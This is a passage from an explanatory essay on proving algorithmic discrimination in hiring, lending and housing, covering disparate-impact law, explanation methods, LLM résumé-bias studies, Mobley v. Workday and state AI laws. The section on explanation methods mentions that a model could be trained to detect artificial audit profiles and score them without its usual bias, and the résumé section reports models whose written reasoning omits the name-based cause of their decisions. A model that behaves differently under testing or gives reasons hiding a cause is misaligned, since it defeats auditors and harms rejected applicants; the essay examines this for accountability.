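A plaintiff usually needs the company's training records, features and outcomes to build an alternative model. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor's work took most of two years, and by then Upstart's model had changed. A plaintiff would have to obtain the data through a lawsuit, and the company's model might also change before the plaintiff finished.

A plaintiff who does get the data can exploit hindsight. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects every capable person in the old records and everyone who has applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity among the new applicants, but would be useless for hiring. A court therefore has to judge how a rival model would perform on people it has never assessed. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past liability using only the data the company had before deployment,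 since the company could not have acted on later data. A court could consider all the data when deciding which model the company should use from now on.

The Office of Legal Counsel's standard for alternatives would make the plaintiff's task much harder, because the employer would win any reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness. In the hypothetical search, models 3 and 5 would probably fail because they are less accurate, and model 2 could fail on cost. An employer in a dispute like Upstart's would have an even easier case, since the experts there disagreed for years about whether the alternative was good enough.

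The standard would also weaken an employer's incentive to search. The best evidence against an employer would be its own record of testing an alternative that had a smaller disparity, worked as well and cost no more. If the employer never searched, the plaintiff would have to find and test an alternative.

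## How opaque models complicate proof and defence

An applicant who wants to propose a better model, or to prove that the current one discriminates, first has to find out what the current one does. The company may keep the model secret. The model may be so complex that its own developers cannot explain its decisions. Or the company may not know its applicants' race or sex, so nobody can compare groups. All three problems are called opacity. A court order can end secrecy but does little about the other two.

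### Secrecy, complexity and missing data

Kim (2017) notes in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that the real effects of hiring software are hard to document because developers treat their methods as proprietary and employers keep personnel data confidential. A plaintiff can demand the model once a lawsuit is under way, but an applicant who never learns that software scored her is unlikely to sue.

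Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that reading an algorithm's code does not reveal what it will do; one has to run it. Even if an employer disclosed every weight in a neural network, the court would still not know why the network rejected a particular person.

Missing data are a common problem in credit, because lenders generally may not ask about race unless the loan is a mortgage. They can estimate it instead. According to Husch Blackwell, the CFPB signalled in its 2026 rule that lenders may still do this to monitor their own results. The usual method combines a person's surname with their address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black adults and 0.01% of its white adults:

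odds that the applicant is Black = (0.50 × 0.03) / (0.50 × 0.01) = 3 to 1, or 75%

The method works badly for surnames that Black and white families share, for people who took a spouse's name, and for people who live where few others of their race do. These mistakes can distort a disparity in either direction. Suppose a lender approves 50% of 400 Black applicants and 70% of 600 white applicants, and the method mislabels a fifth of each group:

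| | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True figures | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Estimate, if mistakes are random | 55.5% | 67.1% | 0.83 |
| Estimate, if mistakes follow neighbourhood wealth | 46.4% | 74.3% | 0.62 |

Random mistakes mix the two groups and hide part of the gap, so this lender would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. In the last row, the mislabelled Black applicants live in wealthy, mostly white areas and the lender approves 70% of them, while the mislabelled white applicants live in poorer, mostly Black areas and it approves 50%. The estimated gap is then larger than the real one. Collecting more applications would not correct either error.

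### What the legal tests demand

| Element | What a party must supply | Difficulty with an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The employer's lawful, reasonably specific reason | The employer may know only that the score was too low |
| Motive | Proof that someone acted because of race or sex | A model has no motive, and the developers' records may be secret |
| Particular practice | The practice that causes the disparity | The applicant may not know that the employer used a model |
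| Causation | Evidence linking that practice to the disparity | Nobody may have recorded the applicants' groups |
| Job relatedness | Proof that the practice relates to the work | The employer may not know why the scores predict anything |
| Less discriminatory alternative | A workable practice with a smaller disparity | The plaintiff needs the training data to build one |

Opacity can hurt the employer as well as the applicant. Suppose an employer explains that it rejected an applicant because she scored 0.55 and the threshold was 0.60. The explanation is precise and true, but it does not identify anything in her record. If a court finds it as vague as "best qualified", the employer fails at a step that most employers pass easily. If the court accepts the explanation, the applicant has little to attack, because a score contains no contradictions for her to point out.

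A discriminatory motive has to come from people. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the algorithm that builds the screener from data. People choose the trainer's target, features and examples, so a plaintiff should look for a discriminatory purpose in the records of those choices. If the employer bought its model, another company's employees made those choices.

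### When a model's accuracy is its defence

An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job related. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, worry that a learned model makes this defence too easy. The developer chooses a legitimate target, such as good performance, and training finds whatever predicts it. If predicting the target is enough to show job-relatedness, an employer can defend almost any competently trained model, however many members of a group it excludes. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, an essay written as a fictional court opinion, also considers a model that predicts a legitimate goal but has a disparate impact.

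Kim replies that it is "tautological" to ask whether a data-mining model is "job related" if that only means correlated with the job, because the model consists of such correlations. In Kim's view, the legal question should be what the correlation means and whether it gives a reliable basis for predicting how someone will work. Unrepresentative records, coding errors and poorly chosen variables can all make a model systematically wrong, so an employer would have to test its target and its data as well as its predictions.

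In the earlier example of biased supervisors, employment gaps predicted ratings, and an employer could present this as validation. Such a test could show that the gaps don't predict ratings once the employer looks at women and men separately. The employer can run the test only if it knows its employees' sex, and it would still need a better measure of performance, such as error counts, to discover that the supervisors were biased.

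In large data sets, even very weak correlations can be statistically significant. With records of 100,000 employees, a correlation of 0.01 between a feature and performance would be more than three standard errors from zero, although the feature would account for only 0.01% of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that courts should replace significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness. Courts would then judge an algorithm's validity by whether it reflects the essential functions of the job, as identified by a proper job analysis.

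Kim's argument is harder to reconcile with existing law if it requires a causal explanation for every feature, because the Uniform Guidelines accepted a significant correlation with job performance. A court can require less than a causal explanation and still reject circular evidence, such as validation against unchecked ratings. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's looser standard, however, an accurate model would almost always pass.

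### Reasons for refusing credit

Title VII does not require employers to tell applicants why they were rejected, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to do so. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must send a notice of adverse action that gives its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. The lender must send this notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to write that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

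The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, requires the reasons to match the factors that the lender scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness is unclear, such as "age of automobile". But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. A borrower therefore learns which factors mattered, but not whether one of them served as a proxy for her national origin.

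The comment accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The two can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
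| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 22 | 15 | 17 |
| Credit history | 30 | 35 | 50 | 5 | 20 |

A lender giving two reasons would list length of residence and income under the first method, and income and credit history under the second, and both notices would comply.

The rule makes no exception for complex models. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), from Consumer Finance Monitor, explains that under a second circular lenders may not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons are inaccurate.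 As the CFPB (2023) observed, some models use data with no intuitive connection to repayment, and a form written for older models may not list such data.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register (2025) notice gives general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and does not identify an error in either circular. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not end it. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). A lender with a complex model must still give accurate reasons, but the CFPB has announced cuts to its enforcement. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require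 banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

### How explanation methods can mislead

A lender can easily choose which reasons to give for a decision when each factor adds a separate number of points to the score. In a complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Lenders can use explanation methods that change an applicant's details, measure how the score changes, and attribute part of the score to each factor. Some methods fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that applicant. Others average each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that these explanations approximate the model and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible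 for the least interpretable models.

Even an exact division of the score can mislead. Suppose an applicant loses 60 points. Income accounts for 10 of them, credit history for 8, existing debts for 7 and late payments for 5. The other 30 come from ten features that all reflect her neighbourhood, at 3 points each. A notice listing the four largest reasons would not mention her neighbourhood, although the neighbourhood features together lowered her score as much as the four listed reasons combined.

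Changing details one at a time also creates profiles of people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its scores for them are weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. A dishonest developer could exploit this by training a model to recognise artificial cases and score them without the bias it applies to real applicants.

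An explanation can also be correct and still hide discrimination. For the gap model, it would list the employment gap as the main reason without showing that such gaps are linked to sex.

### What happens when only the name changes

Language models can explain a decision in words, so they seem to offer an alternative to these methods. Researchers have tested how these models screen résumés by adapting a method from studies of human employers. They give a model two copies of the same résumé, one with a name common among Black Americans and one with a name common among white Americans, and compare the decisions. Any consistent difference must come from the names.

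*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on 111 real résumés from information technology, using four differently worded instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three leading companies, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning removed the gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

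Any gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing references to diversity from the company's description made little difference. When the résumé had no name, the open models still reacted to indirect clues, favouring members of alumni networks at Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of networks at Georgetown and Emory.

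Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning, either through a keyword search or when GPT-4o reviewed it. They also found none when they examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision after the demographic signal changed. An employer that offered such text as its reason for rejecting someone would be giving a plausible account that omits a cause of the decision. The name swap would be better evidence of that cause because it changes one thing and reverses the result, which is the test for but-for causation described in *Bostock*. It would not prove that anyone at the company intended race or sex to affect the decision.

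Karvonen and Marks then removed the information from inside four open models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran each model on invented texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They found the midpoint between the groups on that direction, b, and adjusted every activation v as the model read a résumé:

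v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

If texts about Black people average 2 on this direction and texts about white people average 6, the adjustment sets every text's activation on that direction to 4 and changes nothing else. The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The adjustment also reduced the gap caused by college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the adjustment from other clues.

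This method is easier to defend legally than a fairness penalty. It applies the same operation to every applicant, does not require knowing anyone's race, and sets no target for selection rates. It aims to stop race from affecting the decision. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

Newer studies disagree about the direction of the gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 matched pairs each, using real job advertisements. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human employers. Every later model tested either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured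 women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that models favoured men when asked about pay instead of interviews. Five models estimated salaries for 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, and their estimates were between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions. Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used terms such as "decisive" and the female versions used terms such as "empathetic". When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer that tests its software only on interviews could therefore miss a disparity in pay.

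An average gap of zero can also hide individual effects. In Gao and colleagues' test, every model released since 2024 treated at least 547 pairs differently. Some of these differences may have been due to the particular name rather than to race. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing the name left the facts largely stable but shifted the evaluative language, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, the changes went in both directions, so an ordinary audit of group averages might not detect them. If 30 white applicants and 30 Black applicants lose an interview because of their names, the selection rates stay equal, but 60 people may have a complaint of disparate treatment, and after *Ames* the same legal standard would apply to all of them.

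### The argument that algorithms make proof easier

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should become easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. A manager may lie about why he rejected a woman, or may not know. An investigator with access to the algorithm, even one who doesn't understand its code, can change an applicant's features and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also examine what the algorithm was trained to predict and on which data, and work out how much of a disparity comes from the target, the features, the training or real differences between the applicants.

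The résumé experiments support much of this argument. Karvonen and Marks gave the same model the same résumé under different names and found disparities that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Nobody can test a manager this way, because the manager would remember the résumé from the first reading.

The experiments also show that an investigator must carefully reproduce the original conditions. The same model can produce a gap of 2 points or 11, depending on the text around the résumé, so a plaintiff who tests a public version with her own instructions may learn little about the employer's system. The vendor may also have replaced the model by the time of trial. Changing only an applicant's sex would not expose the gap model, because sex is not one of its inputs.

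Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these benefits depend on regulation. They want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without such safeguards. Their case is therefore much stronger for an investigator with full access than for a rejected applicant who has only an automated email.

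### Why outcome statistics cannot identify a hidden quota

Access to the selection process matters just as much when the results look fair. Suppose two employers choose from the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example. The first removes an irrelevant feature from its model, applies one threshold to everyone, and happens to select 192 people from group A and 128 from group B. The second keeps its old model and fixes those numbers in advance.

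The two employers could hire the same 320 people. Their selection rates, error rates and later performance records would be identical, so both would satisfy the same outcome-based definitions of fairness, even though only the second used a quota.

Repeating the same result can raise suspicion of a quota, because a fair lottery would give group B exactly 128 places in three rounds running only about once in 5,800 attempts. But an employer using a quota could avoid this pattern by varying the number slightly. Unequal selection rates do not rule out a quota, because an employer could reserve just enough places for group B to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

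An investigator with the second employer's original scores would quickly find that each group had faced a different cutoff. The adjustment is harder to detect if the developer makes it during training, because the model's scores can then already favour group B when the employer applies a single cutoff. The evidence would be in the trainer's instructions, such as a penalty for unequal selection rates, and in the record of which models the developer rejected and why. An employer that deletes those records also destroys its best evidence that it had no quota.

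## Lawsuits and state rules on automated decisions

Rejected applicants rarely see a hiring model's records unless a court or regulator makes the company produce them. The best-known lawsuit over such a model is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California about widely used recruitment software. The court has settled some questions about who can sue and whom they can sue, but no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Several states have written their own rules. Some hold companies responsible for a model's effects, while Texas's rule requires discriminatory intent.

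### Suing the software company instead of the employer

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

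The federal statutes bind employers and employment agencies, so Mobley had to show that a software company could be one or the other. In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint because it did not show that Workday was an employment agency, but let him try again, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

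Lin accepted that theory in July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had delegated to it the traditional employer's task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to move towards an interview. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. But a spreadsheet maker would not be an agent if an employer used its program to sort applicants by birth date and discard the older ones, because the spreadsheet is not involved in choosing whom to reject.

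At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that deliberately designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable.

Mobley's disparate-impact claims survived even though he had no data on selection rates. Lin compared his rejections to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified people like him. That comparison is generous to Mobley, because his applications all shared one career history, and an unusual feature of it could explain every rejection. But a complaint only has to make discrimination plausible.

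Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but the Supreme Court held in *Feeney* that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. If Workday's records show an intent to discriminate, Mobley can ask to restore the claims.

### The age collective

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. People have to opt in to a collective action, unlike most class actions. The deadline to opt in was March 7, 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers,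 Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb.

Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, because its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin answered that the size of an alleged wrong is no reason not to tell its possible victims about the case.

Workday also denied that it recommends anyone. One of its features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a low score could count as a refusal to recommend, and told the two sides to work out which scores should count.

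Employers can switch these features off, and the effects may differ between employers. Lin did not think this prevented a joint case, since statistics can show the net effect of a common system even if some employers' results are unremarkable. But she applied a lenient standard. Once both sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can try to show that its system does not work uniformly and ask her to break up the collective.

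### The rulings of 2026

On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination act. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts had held that only existing employees can. Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the act to applicants, and that *Loper Bright* had undermined an earlier ruling in applicants' favour. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin replied that the earlier ruling did not rely on deference to an agency, and that courts may still find the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive.

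The order repeated a conclusion about applicants that Lin had already reached in a 2024 footnote, so Bussing's summary in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, "not much, carry on", is fair in that respect. But the whole age collective depends on that conclusion, and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, has not ruled on it in this case. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The parties may therefore litigate for years over a claim that a higher court later rejects.

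On May 29, a magistrate judge made the applicants' claims harder to prove. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report two refusals:

- Workday could keep its bias tests secret. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered them. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not give up that protection.
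- Workday did not have to produce its customers' records on applicants. Its contracts let it disclose them under a court order, but it had no right to demand them from customers, so it did not "control" them.

A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably get much of this data. Some employers that received subpoenas told the applicants to ask Workday instead. The magistrate did order Workday to hand over the demographic reports on its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling on applicant data almost entirely to the wording of Workday's contracts, which other vendors can copy.

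On June 22, Lin let claims under California's civil rights law proceed, even for people who live and applied outside the state. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Workday did not dispute this, according to HR Dive. Under state law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not have to prove a case against an employer first. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a cancer survivor with asthma may argue that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for her health. Lin struck out two theories that the applicants had added without permission: that the tools exclude Asian Americans, and that Workday is liable for using them on its own applicants.

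These rulings do not address how the software performs. The applicants still have to show that it scores older, Black or disabled people lower, and that Workday's algorithms, rather than each employer's settings, cause the gap. Workday says its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That partly answers a claim of intentional discrimination, but not a claim of disparate impact. If the applicants prove a disparity by age, Workday can defend itself by proving that the software relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

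### Tenants, policyholders and borrowers

Cases outside employment have also ended, or paused, before any court judged a model.

SafeRent scores people who apply to rent homes. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a government housing voucher, sued after a landlord rejected her because of her score. She and others argued that the formula counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, which pays most of a tenant's rent. They said it therefore excluded Black and Hispanic applicants without good reason. In 2023, a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claim proceed even though landlords make the final decision. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validate the score, a remedy that changes what the company measures without setting a target for any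 group.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois allege that the insurer's automated fraud screening subjects their claims to more paperwork and delay. They had no access to the software, so they relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders and on research about biased algorithms. In September 2023, a federal judge let part of their Fair Housing Act case go forward on this basis. As in *Mobley*, the plaintiffs got past the first stage with a plausible account of how a model could discriminate, but they would still need evidence at trial.

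The Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for disparate impact. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and oversee them more closely. A regulator can demand such changes without first building a rival model, which a private plaintiff may have to do. States can still use their own consumer protection laws this way even though the CFPB has abandoned the effects test.

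### How a pooled audit can hide adverse impact

Researchers have had better access to one hiring tool than the *Mobley* plaintiffs have had to Workday's. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, whose software screens applicants by how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Under the researchers' agreement with pymetrics, the company could not edit or block the research.

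For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from random people in its database. Some positions shared a model. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, and an employer is unlikely to look at the rest. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before use.

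Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics' own researchers had done. They then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and counted adverse impact when the impact ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Selection rate, pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
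|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |

The last column corrects for the false positives expected from running hundreds of tests. Even after this correction, about a tenth of the positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions were popular and received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have passed.

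A small invented example shows how the pooled figures conceal this. Suppose a vendor screens for ten positions, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One position | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| The other nine | 540 of 900 | 504 of 900 | 0.93 |
| All ten | 600 of 1,000 | 534 of 1,000 | 0.89 |

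A vendor can comfortably pass the four-fifths rule overall even when one employer using its software rejects one group's applicants far more often than another's. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues imagine software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet selects equal shares of each sex overall. Good results in other jobs don't help a person who was excluded from this one. Similarly, in *Teal*, later promotions could not excuse a discriminatory exam.

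This is awkward for both sides in *Mobley*. The applicants want to prove the net effect of Workday's system across many employers. If a court accepts pooled figures, Workday can also rely on them, and might avoid liability with a pooled impact ratio of 0.90 even though some customers' results are much worse. A plaintiff who sues one employer over one position avoids that problem, but has far fewer applicants to count.

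The study has limits as legal evidence. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and many lived outside the United States. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how well the applicants would have done the job, or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so they do not claim that any employer broke the law.

They also found that the software kept rejecting the same people. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, which was the average, that would happen to about one person in 6,000. One reason is that pymetrics stores each person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other jobs. In a separate experiment that sent invented résumés to 108 large companies, repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict.

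Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics, but the study did not examine Workday's system. The study is still a reason for caution in interpreting his 100 rejections. If one vendor's software produced them, they may be more likely to share a cause, but that cause need not be race, age or disability.

### New York City's published ratios

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using some automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also publish each tool's impact ratios by sex and race, and tell applicants that they use it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.50 and still comply.

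*Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a count of 391 employers in which 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. These ratios offer limited reassurance, since the pooled pymetrics ratios were also high, at 0.90 and above. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them all, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Readers may therefore learn little from a published ratio about the employer that posted it.

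Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. An employer with unfavorable results may conclude that a person makes the real decision and that it doesn't have to publish them, so the 96% figure may come from the employers with the best results.

*Applied and Filtered* shows that an audit that checks only a single hiring ratio can also miss disparities in shortlisting. At a public employment agency in Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, and the difference was not significant. But the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

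### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado went further in 2024 with an act covering AI in employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and other important decisions. It required developers and companies using their systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems would have had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when it helped make a decision, and give anyone turned down the reasons and a chance to appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act. A company could defend itself by following a recognised scheme for managing AI risks, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards institute.

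The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age or another protected attribute. Because of the word "unlawful", a disparity would not have met the definition if the company could justify it under existing law. The definition also excluded the use of AI to test a company's own systems for discrimination, or to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

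In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he singled out Colorado's act, saying it might force models to produce false results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the act in court, and in April 2026 the Justice Department added a claim that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause.

The equal-protection argument has two parts. First, the act could push companies to adjust results by race because it made them responsible for unintended effects. The Office of Legal Counsel later made the same objection to Title VII's disparate-impact rules. Second, the act exempted efforts to increase diversity, so it appeared to tolerate differential treatment of some groups but not others.

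The first argument can be answered in the same way as the federal version. The act required care, not equal selection rates, and a company could comply by dropping a useless feature or documenting why a feature mattered. The charge about false results is also weaker than it sounds, because the act did not require anyone to replace an accurate model whose disparity was lawful.

The exemption is harder to defend. If it covered only wider advertising, it resembled the outreach that *Ricci* allows. But its wording could also have covered software that shows a vacancy to Black candidates and hides it from white ones. Colorado could not have made that lawful under Title VII, but it would have denied people the protection of its own law because of their race. A court could have dealt with this by striking out the exemption and keeping the duty of care.

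After an earlier delay, the act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but the legislature amended it, and the new duties start on January 1, 2027. Courts generally do not rule on wording that a legislature has replaced, so they may never fully decide whether the Justice Department's objections to the 2024 text are valid. The same question arises for other states' rules.

### States that look at effects and states that look at intent

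California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on discriminatory effects to automated decisions. Employers must keep related data for four years, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Rules Expanding the FEHA's Reach to AI Tool Developers*. A court may consider whether and how well the employer tested for bias. This gives companies a reason to disclose the kind of bias tests that Workday's lawyers have kept secret, because an employer can hardly rely on results it refuses to show.

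Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. The zip code ban is easy to check, but a model can often recover much of the same information from a person's school or commute. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted general disparate-impact rules that cover housing and lending as well as jobs, and apply to automated tools.

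Texas took the opposite approach. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

| Rule | What breaks it | Does a large disparity count? |
|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Discriminatory intent or an unjustified effect | Yes, it can start a claim |
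| Illinois AI amendment | A discriminatory effect, or postcodes used as a proxy | Yes |
| New Jersey rules | An unjustified effect | Yes, it can start a claim |
| Texas AI law | Intent to discriminate | Only as evidence of intent |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Failing to audit, publish or give notice | The employer must publish it |

The earlier model rejected 40% of women and 5% of men because of gaps in their employment. In California or New Jersey, those rates would be strong initial evidence for a claim, and the employer would have to justify using the feature. In Texas, the state would have to show that someone chose or kept the feature in order to exclude women, and no one did in this example, where the model learned it from biased ratings. But the Texas law does not protect the employer from Title VII, so a rejected woman there could still bring a federal disparate-impact claim.

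### Can rules about outputs survive?

Courts could strike down rules that judge a model by its outputs if they decide that responding to racial disparities is itself racial discrimination. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, gives a narrow reading of the 2023 admissions decision that would let lawmakers keep such rules.

That reading is more convincing for some rules than for others. New York City only requires employers to measure and publish disparities, so no applicant gains or loses a place because of race. In California and New Jersey, a disparity starts an inquiry, which the employer can end by justifying its practice. A rule requiring every model to reach an impact ratio of 0.80 would be much harder to defend, because a company with an accurate model might be able to comply only by shifting places from one group to another.

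A state can reduce the risk by requiring companies to remove unjustified features or adopt a better model for everyone, so that no correction depends on the race of the person being scored. The Justice Department's objection would still apply, because it covers any measure meant to change racial results. If the Supreme Court accepted that objection, even the rules in California and New Jersey would be in doubt as they apply to race, while Texas's law would be largely unaffected.
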